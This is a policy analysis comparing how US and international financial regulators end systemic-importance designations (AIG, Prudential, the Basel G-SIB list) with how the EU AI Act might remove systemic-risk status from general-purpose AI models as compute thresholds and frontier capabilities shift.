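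Even durable removal might not end Heron's designation, since the model could still match the best models in other fields. Kestrel's provider would have to reduce the model's ability to work unsupervised, which led to its designation but may be what customers pay for. Unlike GE, which could sell its riskiest businesses for billions of dollars, a provider can't sell the abilities it removes from a model.

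The provider could instead train a replacement from scratch on filtered data and withdraw the original. A new main training run should produce a new model, with its own compute total and, if necessary, its own notification. This would be expensive, but it is the clearest way to separate the replacement from the original model's history.

Distillation would be cheaper but legally less certain. It would pass Heron's abilities on to a new model without adding Heron's own compute to the new model's total. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, which is partly why it defined "model" broadly. It might treat the distilled version as the same model as Heron, much as FSOC applied the old GE Capital's designation to the company that replaced it in the 2015 reorganization.

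## How AIG and Prudential were released and US policy moved to activities

Before asking for release, GE Capital sold most of the businesses that worried FSOC. AIG had changed less when FSOC released it in September 2017, and Prudential was bigger at its release in October 2018 than at its designation. Both releases depended partly on a new estimate of how many customers would withdraw their money in a crisis. In December 2019, FSOC changed its general policy to make designation a last resort.

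### What changed at AIG

AIG needed a federal bailout of about $180 billion in the 2008 crisis, largely because it had sold other firms protection against losses on mortgage debt. It then sold many of its businesses, and by the end of 2012, months before its designation, its assets had fallen from more than $1 trillion to $549 billion. FSOC's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* for the release compares AIG's position at that point with its position four years later.

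| Measure | End of 2012 | End of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $549 billion | $498 billion |
| Total debt | $73 billion | $31 billion |
| Short-term debt and loans secured on securities | $14 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Net amount owed on derivatives | $4.1 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Protection that other firms traded against an AIG default | $70 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Insurance liabilities | $280 billion | $275 billion |

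Selling ILFC, an aircraft leasing company, accounted for $24 billion of the $42 billion fall in AIG's debt. AIG also sold United Guaranty, a large mortgage insurer, on the last day of 2016. An AIG default would therefore have hurt lenders and trading partners much less than before. The largest known holding of AIG's debt fell from $9.1 billion in 2012 to $0.6 billion by 2016.

Selling an aircraft leasing company did not address the Council's other main concern, which came from AIG's insurance business. That business hardly shrank. AIG had sold about $124 billion of annuities, or retirement savings contracts, that customers could cash in early, about four-fifths of it without a surrender charge. In 2013, the Council had feared that frightened customers would withdraw so much that AIG would have to sell its corporate bonds quickly, pushing down prices for everyone else.

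### What changed in the Council's analysis

In 2013, the Council considered the full amount that customers could demand immediately and also used a 30-day scenario adapted from the rating agency A.M. Best. In the 2017 version of that scenario, customers cash in 15% of life insurance policies and 50% of annuities within a month.

Four years later, the Council called it "highly unlikely" that customers would withdraw everything they could. It kept the A.M. Best scenario but added milder examples from AIG's own customers in late 2008 and from several insurers that failed in 1991. At First Executive, one of those insurers, customers withdrew 20.3% of annuities in one quarter.

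The Council redacted the amounts that these examples implied for AIG, but applying the published rates to the $124 billion of annuities shows roughly how much the choice matters.

| Assumption | Annuity withdrawals |
|---|---|
| AIG's rates in late 2008 | About $8 billion in three months |
| First Executive's rate in early 1990 | About $25 billion in three months |
| A.M. Best scenario | $62 billion in one month |
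| Every customer leaves | $124 billion |

The highest figure is more than 15 times the lowest, although every row covers the same company. The 2013 approach gave a ceiling on withdrawals, which is a poor estimate of what customers would probably do. The new examples also had problems. The government rescued AIG in September 2008, and the Council acknowledged that more customers would probably have left without the rescue. The insurers that failed in 1991 were far smaller than AIG and failed when the wider financial system was fairly calm. When Council staff asked A.M. Best's analysts about the assumptions in the agency's scenario, the analysts cited no historical cases to support them.

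AIG could also delay many payments for up to six months, and state regulators could freeze withdrawals. Either step might prevent a fire sale at AIG, but the Council recognized that it might also make customers of other insurers worry about their money and rush to withdraw it.

### Whether six votes were enough

Jay Clayton, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recused himself from the AIG decision. The other nine voting members voted 6–3 for release. The law requires two-thirds of the voting members "then serving", including the council's chair. Six votes are two-thirds of nine, but counting all ten members would have required seven.

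Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, who chaired the Financial Stability Oversight Council, decided that a recused member is not "then serving" for the matter in question. Some members asked for more time, so he postponed the result for a week. According to the council's minutes, the members approved his interpretation on September 29, 2017, again by 6–3 with the same three dissenting. Mnuchin then declared the designation rescinded.

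Melvin Watt, director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency and one of the dissenters, explained his objection in FSOC's *Views of Financial Stability Oversight Council Members Regarding Rescission of Determination*. He thought the law required seven votes. The Council had settled that question by a vote that needed only a simple majority, and in his view it had also decided the release by a simple majority. Mark McWatters, chairman of the National Credit Union Administration, had taken separate legal advice and supported Mnuchin's interpretation.

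Watt's reading fits the wording better. Clayton still held his seat, and "then serving" more naturally excludes vacant seats than members with a conflict of interest. The majority's reading has a practical advantage, because otherwise a recusal has the same effect as a no vote. That reading also applies to new designations, so with one member recused, six votes can now impose the status as well as remove it.

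### The members' arguments about AIG

Christopher Giancarlo, chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, emphasized AIG's retreat from derivatives and argued that the company would not qualify for designation if the Council were considering it for the first time. He also cited the fall in the amount of protection bought against an AIG default as a sign that markets saw less risk. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the whole market for such protection had shrunk. It also concerns how likely AIG was to default rather than how its distress would affect others.

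McWatters called the new analysis of fire sales more nuanced and probably more accurate. Roy Woodall, the Council's independent insurance expert, voted for release but doubted that reviews should focus on changes at all. The statutory test is whether a company could threaten financial stability, and he thought AIG could not. He still worried about annuities with guaranteed features and wanted regulators to keep watching them.

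Keith Noreika, the acting Comptroller of the Currency, went much further and objected to designating individual nonbanks, because he thought it was arbitrary to single out one competitor and spare another. He wrote, "It is good we are getting out of that line of business starting today." His argument supported releasing any designated company, regardless of the facts about AIG.

Martin Gruenberg, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replied most directly to the new analysis. He argued that customers could withdraw their money as easily as in 2013 and that AIG's life insurance and annuity business had grown. He added that the Council had changed the assumptions it used in the original decision and two later reviews, and that small failures in moderate conditions offered little guidance about a company of AIG's size in a severe crisis.

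Richard Cordray, director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said that GE Capital had shrunk deliberately, whereas AIG had shrunk because its business model "blew up". A company's reason for shrinking does not affect how much damage its distress would do now, though in AIG's case it may be a reason to distrust the managers.

Watt accepted that AIG no longer met the first legal standard, which concerns distress. He dissented because the Council had never separately assessed the second standard, under which a company's activities can pose a threat even without distress. It would be odd to keep a company designated on a ground that the Council had never found to apply, although the statute's reference to "standards" in the plural gives his view some support.

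### Prudential grew before its release

The Council designated Prudential in 2013 by a vote of 7–2. The company contested its designation during the review that began in 2016. That November, nine days after the presidential election, it asked the Council to pause the review until the court ruled on the government's appeal in the MetLife case. A year later it asked the Council to resume, and the Council released it on October 16, 2018.

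FSOC's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* (2018) for Prudential describes the company as the largest life insurance organization in the United States. Its assets had grown by 17% since 2012, to $832 billion. The nominal value of its derivatives had risen from $230 billion to $315 billion, and it was borrowing more against securities. FSOC found that Prudential's total links to financial markets had not changed significantly. The company still had hundreds of legal entities, which would make it hard to wind up. Its fortunes closely followed the stock market, so it might get into trouble just when other firms were weak.

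Some measures had improved. Prudential's long-term debt had fallen from $25 billion to $17 billion and its shareholders' equity had risen from $39 billion to $54 billion, so it could absorb larger losses. Large banks had less exposure to it, and it held more assets that it could sell quickly. New Jersey had also gained powers to supervise the whole group.

As with AIG, the Council released Prudential mainly because of its estimate of withdrawals. Using the same examples, it concluded that Prudential was unlikely to have to sell enough assets to disrupt markets. In a ranking of large financial institutions by how much their fire sales could hurt other firms, Prudential came 11th or 16th, depending on the kind of loss that started the sale.

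The Council voted unanimously to release Prudential. Clayton recused himself again, but SEC commissioner Elad Roisman voted on delegated authority, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The last SIFI falls* (2018). The Council therefore did not have to reopen the dispute over how to count a recusal. In *Views of the Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency*, Watt (2018) repeated that the Council should have assessed the second standard separately, but he believed Prudential would pass it and voted for release.

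### Criticism of the Prudential decision

Jeremy Kress, a law professor and former Federal Reserve lawyer, argues in *The Last SIFI* that Prudential simply waited for officials who disliked designation to take control of the Council. The advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform also opposed Prudential's release, in *Regulators were wrong to remove Prudential Financial* (2018).

Kress argues that the Council broke its own rules by reconsidering the 2013 finding. The Council had promised in its guidance that reviews would "focus on" material changes, and he found no change that had made Prudential less dangerous. He seems to read too much into the guidance, since a review can focus on changes and still consider other things. The statute also requires the Council to release a company that no longer meets the standards. His argument is stronger as a complaint about unequal treatment, because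 trade groups had asked the Council in 2014 to reconsider original decisions, and it did so only after its members had changed.

He also criticizes the evidence on withdrawals, for much the same reasons as Gruenberg. He objects most to the A.M. Best scenario, because the Council knew so little about its assumptions. That objection counts against the designation too, since the Council used an adapted version of the same scenario in 2013.

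His best evidence is Prudential's SRISK, an estimate of how much extra capital a company would need after a severe market fall. Prudential's was the third highest among US financial companies, behind Citigroup's and Goldman Sachs's. The Council discounted this result, partly because it thought the measure did not suit the long-term business of insurance. Yet a year earlier it had cited AIG's near-zero SRISK in support of releasing AIG.

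Kress also doubts that New Jersey could make up for the loss of federal oversight. The state could examine the whole group and require measures to manage its risks, but it had no clear power to set capital rules for the parent company and had not tried to do so in the four years since the law passed.

A wrongful release is unlikely to reach a court. Members of the public would struggle to show that it had harmed them personally. A competitor might have the right to sue, but its share of the harm would probably be too small to justify the expense. MetLife, by contrast, had a strong incentive to challenge its own designation.

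### Activities first

The Council unanimously approved new guidance in December 2019, according to regreport.info's *Guidance ‘transforms’ non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019). Under the guidance's activities-based approach, the Council would first look for risky practices across a whole market and ask existing regulators to address them. It would consider designating a company only if that did not work. For example, if many insurers were promising customers instant access to money invested in hard-to-sell bonds, the Council could recommend that state regulators limit the practice.

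The activities-based approach treats competitors more equally than designation does, and it can catch a danger spread among many small firms. But the Council can only recommend rules to other regulators, and the approach may miss a company whose businesses each look ordinary but would do great damage if they failed together.

Before designating a company, the Council would also have to estimate how likely the company was to fall into distress and determine that the expected benefits of designation justified the expected costs. The court in the MetLife case had faulted the Council for omitting both assessments.

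Suppose that an insurer's distress would do $500 billion of damage and that Federal Reserve supervision would prevent a tenth of it. Prudential estimated its compliance costs at $135 million a year, according to Kress. If that were the only cost, designation would be worthwhile whenever the yearly chance of distress was above 0.27%, or about once in 370 years. Designation would therefore be justified if the chance were 1% but not if it were 0.1%, and nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for a company that has never failed.

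The cost-benefit test is sensible in principle, since a designation that costs more than the harm it prevents makes the public worse off. But the Council would hardly ever designate a company if it demanded evidence of the benefits as firm as companies' evidence of their costs.

International regulators also stopped naming individual insurers. In 2013, the Financial Stability Board listed nine as globally systemically important, including AIG, MetLife and Prudential. It suspended the list from 2020 and ended it in December 2022, in favor of monitoring risks across the insurance sector.

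### The reversal in 2023 and the proposal of 2026

The Council replaced the 2019 guidance in November 2023. Venable's *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023) explains that the new guidance dropped the cost-benefit test and the requirement to try an activities-based approach first. The Council also stopped requiring an estimate of the likelihood of distress. Venable's lawyers expected future lawsuits to raise the missing cost-benefit test, but the Council designated no company under the new guidance, so there was no designation to challenge.

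Business groups asked the Treasury in the summer of 2025 to repeal the 2023 guidance, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. On March 25, 2026, the Council voted unanimously to propose returning to most of the 2019 approach, CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Council would focus first on risky activities "rather than single out individual firms", as quoted in CREFC's *FSOC Proposes Changes to Nonbank “Systemically Important” Designation* (2026).

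In *Back to the Future* (2026), the law firm Debevoise expects the proposal to lengthen and narrow the path to designation. The proposal would bring back the assessments of costs and likelihood and add the 180-day period for corrective steps.

Comments closed on May 14, and Treasury staff presented them to the Council two months later, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). The Council did not appear to have adopted a final version by early December, so the 2023 guidance remains in force.

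Congress did not change the legal standards for designation in this period, but a company with the same balance sheet could have faced a fairly low bar for designation in 2018, a high one in 2020 and a lower one again in 2024.

### Politics or correction

The timing favors a political explanation. On November 1, 2016, a week before the presidential election, AIG told the Council that it was not contesting its designation. It asked for release the following July, under a new administration. Noreika's statement shows that at least one member wanted to stop designating nonbanks altogether. But AIG had completed the sale of United Guaranty in the meantime, and Prudential had a legal reason to wait because a ruling on the MetLife appeal might have helped it.

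There is also good evidence that the Council was correcting a weak finding. Janet Yellen, President Obama's choice to lead the Federal Reserve, voted to release AIG. Watt, another Obama appointee, accepted that neither insurer still met the first legal standard. The end of the international list suggests that doubts about designating insurers went beyond one administration, although the United States has a say in the Financial Stability Board's decisions.

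Both explanations can be true, because the Council may correct a mistake only after the members who made it have left. The best way to tell them apart is to apply the new withdrawal estimates to the companies as they used to be. If the AIG of 2012 would also have passed, its later sales were not the reason for its release. The Council did apply the new rates to AIG's 2012 business, but it blacked out the results in a footnote. Those results can hardly still be sensitive, and publishing them would settle much of the argument.

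Later events are less informative. In March 2020, both companies' share prices fell by more than half within weeks, but neither company failed or needed its own bailout. The Federal Reserve had supported the corporate bond market, which also protected the value of insurers' investments. In 2023, rising interest rates contributed to several American bank failures, and both insurers again survived. By then AIG had begun to separate its life and retirement business, so it differed somewhat from the company the Council had released.

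Neither year showed what would happen if one of these insurers were in serious distress. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day in March 2023, which shows how fast a modern run can be. Most of that money came from businesses with uninsured deposits, which are much more likely to be withdrawn in a run than retirement savings. Even so, withdrawal rates from 1991 seem an unreliable guide to the next crisis.

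On balance, AIG's release is easier to explain as a correction than Prudential's. AIG had reduced its debts and its links to other firms, while Prudential's release depended much more on the new withdrawal estimates, which outsiders cannot check. The Council was probably too pessimistic about withdrawals in 2013 and relied too much on mild examples in 2017 and 2018. Politics very likely affected when the Council reconsidered, even if the original finding deserved another look.

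### When the test changes but the model does not

A designation can end because the regulator changes its test, even if the company or model stays much the same. Prudential is the closest American example, though it had reduced its debt. Heron, the hypothetical AI model, would be a clearer example if the Commission raised the compute threshold above the amount used to train it. Customers and other regulators could easily conclude that Heron had become safer, unless the Commission explained that the threshold had changed.

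The American cases are few, and an insurer's danger depends on panicking customers in a way that a model's does not. Still, the cases suggest that, as a precaution, a regulator ending a designation should publish how the company or model does under both the old test and the new one. This would be easier for Heron than for AIG, because an unchanged model has no sales or debt repayments whose effects must be separated from the effect of changing the test.

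## How the list of global systemically important banks is recalculated each year

AIG and Prudential stayed designated until FSOC voted to release them. The yearly list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) instead follows a formula written by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. In October 2025, the Basel Committee (2025) approved that year's results and passed them to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which published the list in November.

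### The formula

The Committee starts with the world's 75 largest banks, measured by total exposures (roughly, everything on the balance sheet plus some commitments off it). It adds any other bank from the previous year's list, and national supervisors can put forward more. Each bank in the sample reports 13 figures, grouped into five categories that each count for 20% of the score.

| Category | Indicators | Weight of each |
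|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on other countries; liabilities to them | 10% |
| Interconnectedness | Assets held with other financial firms; liabilities to them; securities the bank has issued | 6.67% |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients; payments; underwriting; trading volume | 6.67% for the first two, 3.33% for the others |
| Complexity | Derivatives traded off exchanges; assets that are hard to value; certain securities held for trading or sale | 6.67% |

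The Committee divides each of the bank's figures by the total for the whole sample, multiplies by 10,000 to get basis points (hundredths of a percent), and takes the weighted average:

score = 10,000 × Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ / Xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the bank's figure for an indicator, Xᵢ is the sample total and wᵢ is the weight. A bank with 2% of the sample's payments scores 200 on that indicator. The Committee caps the substitutability category at 500 so that dominance in custody or payments alone doesn't give a bank a very high score.

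A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list. Its score also puts it in one of five "buckets". Each bucket has its own surcharge, which is the extra shareholders' capital the bank must hold, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets.

The FSB published the latest list on November 25, 2026. According to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026), the list has the same 29 banks as the year before. BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and Mitsubishi UFJ moved down from bucket 2 to bucket 1. 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) gives the buckets of most of the banks.

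| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, BNY Mellon, Deutsche Bank, Groupe BPCE, ING, Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto-Dominion, Wells Fargo |

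The Committee keeps the top bucket empty to discourage the biggest banks from growing into it. If a bank does reach it, the Committee will add another bucket above it with a higher surcharge.

### Where judgment comes in

Supervisors can override the score only in exceptional cases. They must base an override on the damage the bank's failure would do around the world. They can't consider how likely the bank is to fail, whereas FSOC has argued for a decade over whether it should. They also can't give a bank credit because its home country has good rules for winding up failed banks.

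Defining the indicators also involves judgment, though it is less visible. Since 2022, the Committee has calculated a second score for banks based in the EU's banking union, which treats much of their business in other member countries as domestic. This score can lower a bank's bucket but cannot take it off the list. *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas' cross-border G-Sib activity* (Mok, 2026) reports that the EU's treatment halves the bank's measured cross-border activity, and that a new Basel consultation could cement the practice. There is a reasonable case for the treatment, since the banking union has a common supervisor and common rules for failing banks, but it lowers the figure without changing how much money BNP Paribas has in countries such as Italy.

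### Leaving without asking

Suppose a bank called Castor scores 136. Its figures then stay flat for two years, while growth at other banks raises every sample total by 3% a year.

| Category | Castor's score at the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 125 | 118 |
| Cross-border activity | 190 | 179 |
| Interconnectedness | 140 | 132 |
| Substitutability | 90 | 85 |
| Complexity | 135 | 127 |
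| **Overall** | **136** | **128** |

After one year Castor scores 132 and stays on the list. After two years it scores 128 and comes off, although it has filed only its usual figures and its failure would cost its creditors as many euros as before.

A bank that hasn't shrunk can drop off the list because other banks have grown. This is partly reasonable, since a bigger banking system may absorb the same loss more easily. It also happens only to banks near the cut-off. A bank with a score of 229, the top of bucket 1, that stayed the same size would drop off only after about 19 years of 3% annual growth elsewhere.

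Because scores are based on each bank's share of the sample total, no score would change if every bank in the sample doubled all its figures, although the financial system would probably be more dangerous. The Committee also converts all figures into euros, so a Japanese bank's score can fall because the yen has weakened.

The United States partly avoids making a bank's score depend on its rivals' growth. The Federal Reserve uses a version of the Basel score to decide which American banks are G-SIBs, but it also calculates a second score that replaces each year's sample totals with fixed coefficients. Each bank must meet the higher of the two resulting capital surcharges. If a bank's size doesn't change, its second score stays the same however fast its rivals grow, but the score rises if the bank only keeps up with inflation. Six American banks face domestic surcharges above the Basel ones,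 and the gap is the widest on record (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*). US regulators have proposed adjusting the surcharge calculation each year for GDP growth (Mondaq, *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*). The score of a bank that stayed the same size would then fall as the economy grew, whatever other banks did.

### Who has left, and why

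Nine banks have left since the FSB published its first list in November 2011. One of them came back.

| Bank | Removed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Dexia | 2012 | Governments were winding it down after repeated rescues |
| Commerzbank | 2012 | The FSB cited a decline in its global importance |
| Lloyds | 2012 | The FSB gave the same reason |
| BBVA | 2015 | Its total assets had grown in 2014, the year the data came from |
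| Groupe BPCE | 2017 | It returned in 2018 |
| Nordea | 2018 | It had cut back abroad and moved its Baltic business into a joint venture |
| Royal Bank of Scotland | 2018 | Its assets had fallen from over £2 trillion in 2008 to about £740 billion |
| Credit Suisse | 2023 | UBS took it over in a rescue |
| UniCredit | 2023 | It had sold several businesses, including its Polish bank |

The FSB explained the three removals in 2012, but since then it has mostly just named the banks, so the circumstances of later removals are only likely reasons for them. Most of the banks had shrunk. BBVA is the exception. Its share of the sample may have fallen while it grew, as Castor's did, or supervisors may have changed their minds about it. BBVA is therefore the only possible example of a bank leaving the list mainly because others grew, and a doubtful one.

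A bank that leaves the list can easily return to it. The FSB removed BPCE and put it back a year later, and no official had to admit a mistake either time. GlobalCapital's *European banks move down G-SIB ranks* reported the removal as one of seven changes to that year's list. FSOC, by comparison, would have to repeat its whole designation procedure to bring back Prudential.

Credit Suisse was in the lowest bucket when it collapsed in March 2023. The score measures how much a bank's failure would hurt others, not how likely the bank is to fail. UBS, which took over Credit Suisse, moved up to bucket 2 that year, reflecting the added risk.

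The list has always had 28 to 30 banks, as new members have roughly replaced the ones that left. Four big Chinese banks joined between 2011 and 2015, and a fifth, Bank of Communications, joined in 2023, as 第一财经 notes.

### When a change takes effect

Under the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), a higher surcharge takes effect on January 1, about 14 months after the list is published. If a bank moves to a lower bucket, its surcharge falls immediately unless its national authority decides to delay the reduction.

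A bank's capital requirement can rest on old data. BNP Paribas (2026) says its latest move is based on data from December 31, 2025, but the resulting 2% requirement starts on January 1, 2028, when the data will be two years old. Any further increase, from the 2027 list, would start only in January 2029, so BNP Paribas could be holding capital based on the 2025 data until they are three years old.

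The bank might also never have to meet the higher surcharge. If the 2027 list returned it to bucket 2, the reduction would normally take effect before the increase did. The bank forecasts a higher leverage requirement in 2028, but it assumes that it will keep its new classification in 2027.

The lead time makes sense for increases, because a bank that had to raise billions of euros in a month might have to cut lending instead. Immediate reductions are harder to defend when a score is just below a threshold. The power to delay a reduction helps, but it leaves the decision to an authority that may want to favor its own banks.

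National authorities also keep lists of domestically important banks. BNP Paribas is on the French list, which will require it to hold a buffer of 1.75% in 2027 and 2% in 2028. Only the higher of the global and domestic buffers applies. If BNP Paribas were to leave the global list in 2028, it would still have to hold the 2% French buffer. This makes leaving the global list much less risky than leaving FSOC's, because FSOC has no lower tier for companies it removes.

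### How well it works

Because the review is automatic, the regulator cannot choose to do nothing, whereas FSOC and the European Commission can. The Basel Committee must produce new scores every year for every bank in the sample, including banks whose supervisors would rather avoid an argument.

Outsiders can also check the arithmetic, because the Committee publishes the sample totals, the bucket thresholds and the 13 figures for each bank. A bank and its competitors can see how far it is from the cut-off and what would change that distance. FSOC's estimates for AIG were redacted, so outsiders could not check them this way.

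But a public formula is easier to game. Banks know that most of the figures describe a single day, usually December 31, and some shrink their positions just before it and rebuild them afterward. Supervisors call this "window-dressing". FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'* reports that the Committee, in its research, attributed around half of the year-end contractions at G-SIBs to this practice. The changes were especially large in derivatives, which count toward the complexity category. Complexity moved scores more than any other category in both 2025 and 2026.

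In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed changes to stop window-dressing, in which banks temporarily reduce their apparent importance, mainly by having banks report averages over the year for most indicators (Regulation Tomorrow, *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework*, 2024). The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on October 16, 2026, so window-dressing kept affecting the list for years after supervisors had noticed it.

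Averaging will not remove the sharp cut-off at 130. A bank that scores 131 faces a surcharge of at least 1% and one that scores 129 may face none, although the difference between their scores is too small to mean much. The Committee could make banks move on and off the list less often by requiring a bank to stay below the cut-off for two years running, much like the one-year rule in the EU's Digital Services Act. Castor would then leave a year later, and BPCE would not have left at all. But banks that really had shrunk would face surcharges for an extra year.

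On balance, the method is better than FSOC's at ending designations that no longer fit, but it makes the reason for ending them less clear. A bank's score can fall because the bank became safer, its rivals grew, its currency weakened or its activity was low on December 31.

### What an AI regulator could copy

The annual schedule is the easiest part of the bank process to copy. The European Commission could rescore every systemic-risk model on a fixed date each year, publish the cut-off score, and remove any model that fell below it without waiting for the provider to ask. That would cover models like Heron, whose providers cannot request a reassessment. The Commission could also borrow the idea of a lower tier, so that a model leaving the list kept a few duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

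An AI regulator should not copy the Basel timetable. Suppose Heron finished training in May 2026. On that timetable, its provider would report figures for December 31, 2026, Heron would appear on a list in November 2027, and the provider's extra duties would begin in January 2029, more than two and a half years after training. The provider might have retired Heron by then. Banks need time to raise capital, but a provider can start testing a model much sooner, so the regulator could apply new duties within weeks and rescore models every few months.

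Getting the data would be the bigger problem. The Basel sample includes dozens of banks that are not on the list, and without their figures the Committee could not calculate any bank's share. The Commission does not receive comparable yearly data from providers about models below the compute threshold, including some that may be more capable than their compute suggests. Banks also report in money, under accounting rules, and their supervisors check the figures. AI regulators have no common unit for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, and benchmark results and user counts are less dependable than a bank's accounts.

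The weights in a formula for scoring AI models would be arbitrary, but a regulator could start with a crude formula and improve it. Basel's five equally weighted categories are also a convention that supervisors agreed on, not one derived from the record of past crises. The choice of denominator matters more. If each model were scored by its share of the total for all models, an unchanged model would lose its designation as newer ones overtook it.

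Collecting the data would also burden AI providers, and bank supervisors are trying to reduce the similar burden on banks. Walker (2026) reports in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that raising a size threshold to €350 billion would cut the pool of additional reporting banks by 60%. An AI regulator could begin by asking every provider of a large general-purpose model for a short report on training compute, monthly users and the tools the model can access. The regulator could run the capability tests itself so that the scores were comparable.

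## Whether an AI model should lose its status once newer models overtake it

A bank can leave the list of global systemically important banks because its rivals grew. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests that an AI model could similarly lose its systemic-risk status when newer models overtake it, but neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines provide a way to remove the status on that ground alone.

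### A moving standard and a fixed number

The Act measures high-impact capabilities against "the most advanced models". In paragraph 38 of its guidelines, the European Commission says it expects this level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. An ability that was exceptional in 2024 can therefore be ordinary by 2026.

Under a literal reading of the definition, a model would lose its status once enough better models had appeared, because the test in Article 51 is whether it "has" high-impact capabilities, in the present tense. But if the Act's compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, Heron, the hypothetical model trained with twice that amount, will still be presumed in 2036 to match the best models of that year.

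It is also unclear how many models count as the most advanced. If only the best one did, the status would rarely last long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model has led for as long since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Between December 2025 and June 2026, five models in turn set a new record. The Act's use of the plural "models" suggests that a group near the top counts, but the Commission has not said how far behind the leader a model can be and still belong to it.

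### Raising the threshold

Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, a rule it makes under powers that lawmakers have given it. This is much quicker than amending the Act. The Commission has to consult experts from the member states before it adopts the change. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.

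Under the article, the Commission "shall" adopt such acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. This wording imposes a duty but lets the Commission decide when a change is necessary. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could base the status more directly on what models can do.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power. The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 51, dated July 27, still gives the figure of 10^25 and marks no amendment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July but did not change the figure. The Commission describes the figure as under review, but it had not committed to updating it when Bertuzzi reported on the question in April.

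Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in advice to the Commission in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose reviewing the threshold at regular intervals, with regulators and expert groups assessing it continuously.

Raising the compute threshold would remove the presumption of high-impact capabilities from many models at once. In mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and gave a compute estimate for 25 of them. Only two of the 25, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would therefore have removed the presumption from the other 23, although the Commission could still have found that some of them had high-impact capabilities.

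It would also have been a crude way to separate strong models from weak ones. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is not among the 33, yet it scores 140 on Epoch's index. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and released a month later, scores 138.

### California's yearly review

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Each year, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update that definition so that it covers models at the frontier of AI development. The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026, and its first report is due by January 1, 2027.

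California's department has a schedule, but it can only recommend changes, which the state legislature would then have to enact. The Commission can make changes itself but has no schedule. Combining a schedule with the power to make changes would work better than either approach.

The law also requires the department to consider whether a developer can work out before training if the definition will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The first two criteria favor a compute threshold over benchmarks. Verification is difficult because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI has a method for estimating compute from benchmark scores, but when it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 10^26 FLOP could easily have been trained with half that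 amount.

Raising California's threshold could also have a different effect from raising the EU's. Many of the California law's duties apply to a developer because it has trained a frontier model, so a higher threshold might release the whole company from those duties.

### How many models the threshold will cover

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% confidence intervals). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many citations. Its main projection is that about 30 such models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the Commission raised the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, the number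 of models above it would therefore be large again within a few years.

A threshold set relative to the largest model would keep the number of designated models steadier than a fixed threshold would. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of about 15 models a year trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model at the time of their release. That median stays roughly constant from year to year, although the uncertainty around it is wide. Raising the threshold to about a third of the largest model's compute would cover around seven models a year.

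One possible test would limit the status to models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest training run. If the Commission kept applying that test after release, a model that started at the frontier would lose the status after about 18 months. This assumes, as Epoch AI does in its main projection, that the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year.

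### How far behind Llama 3.1 405B is

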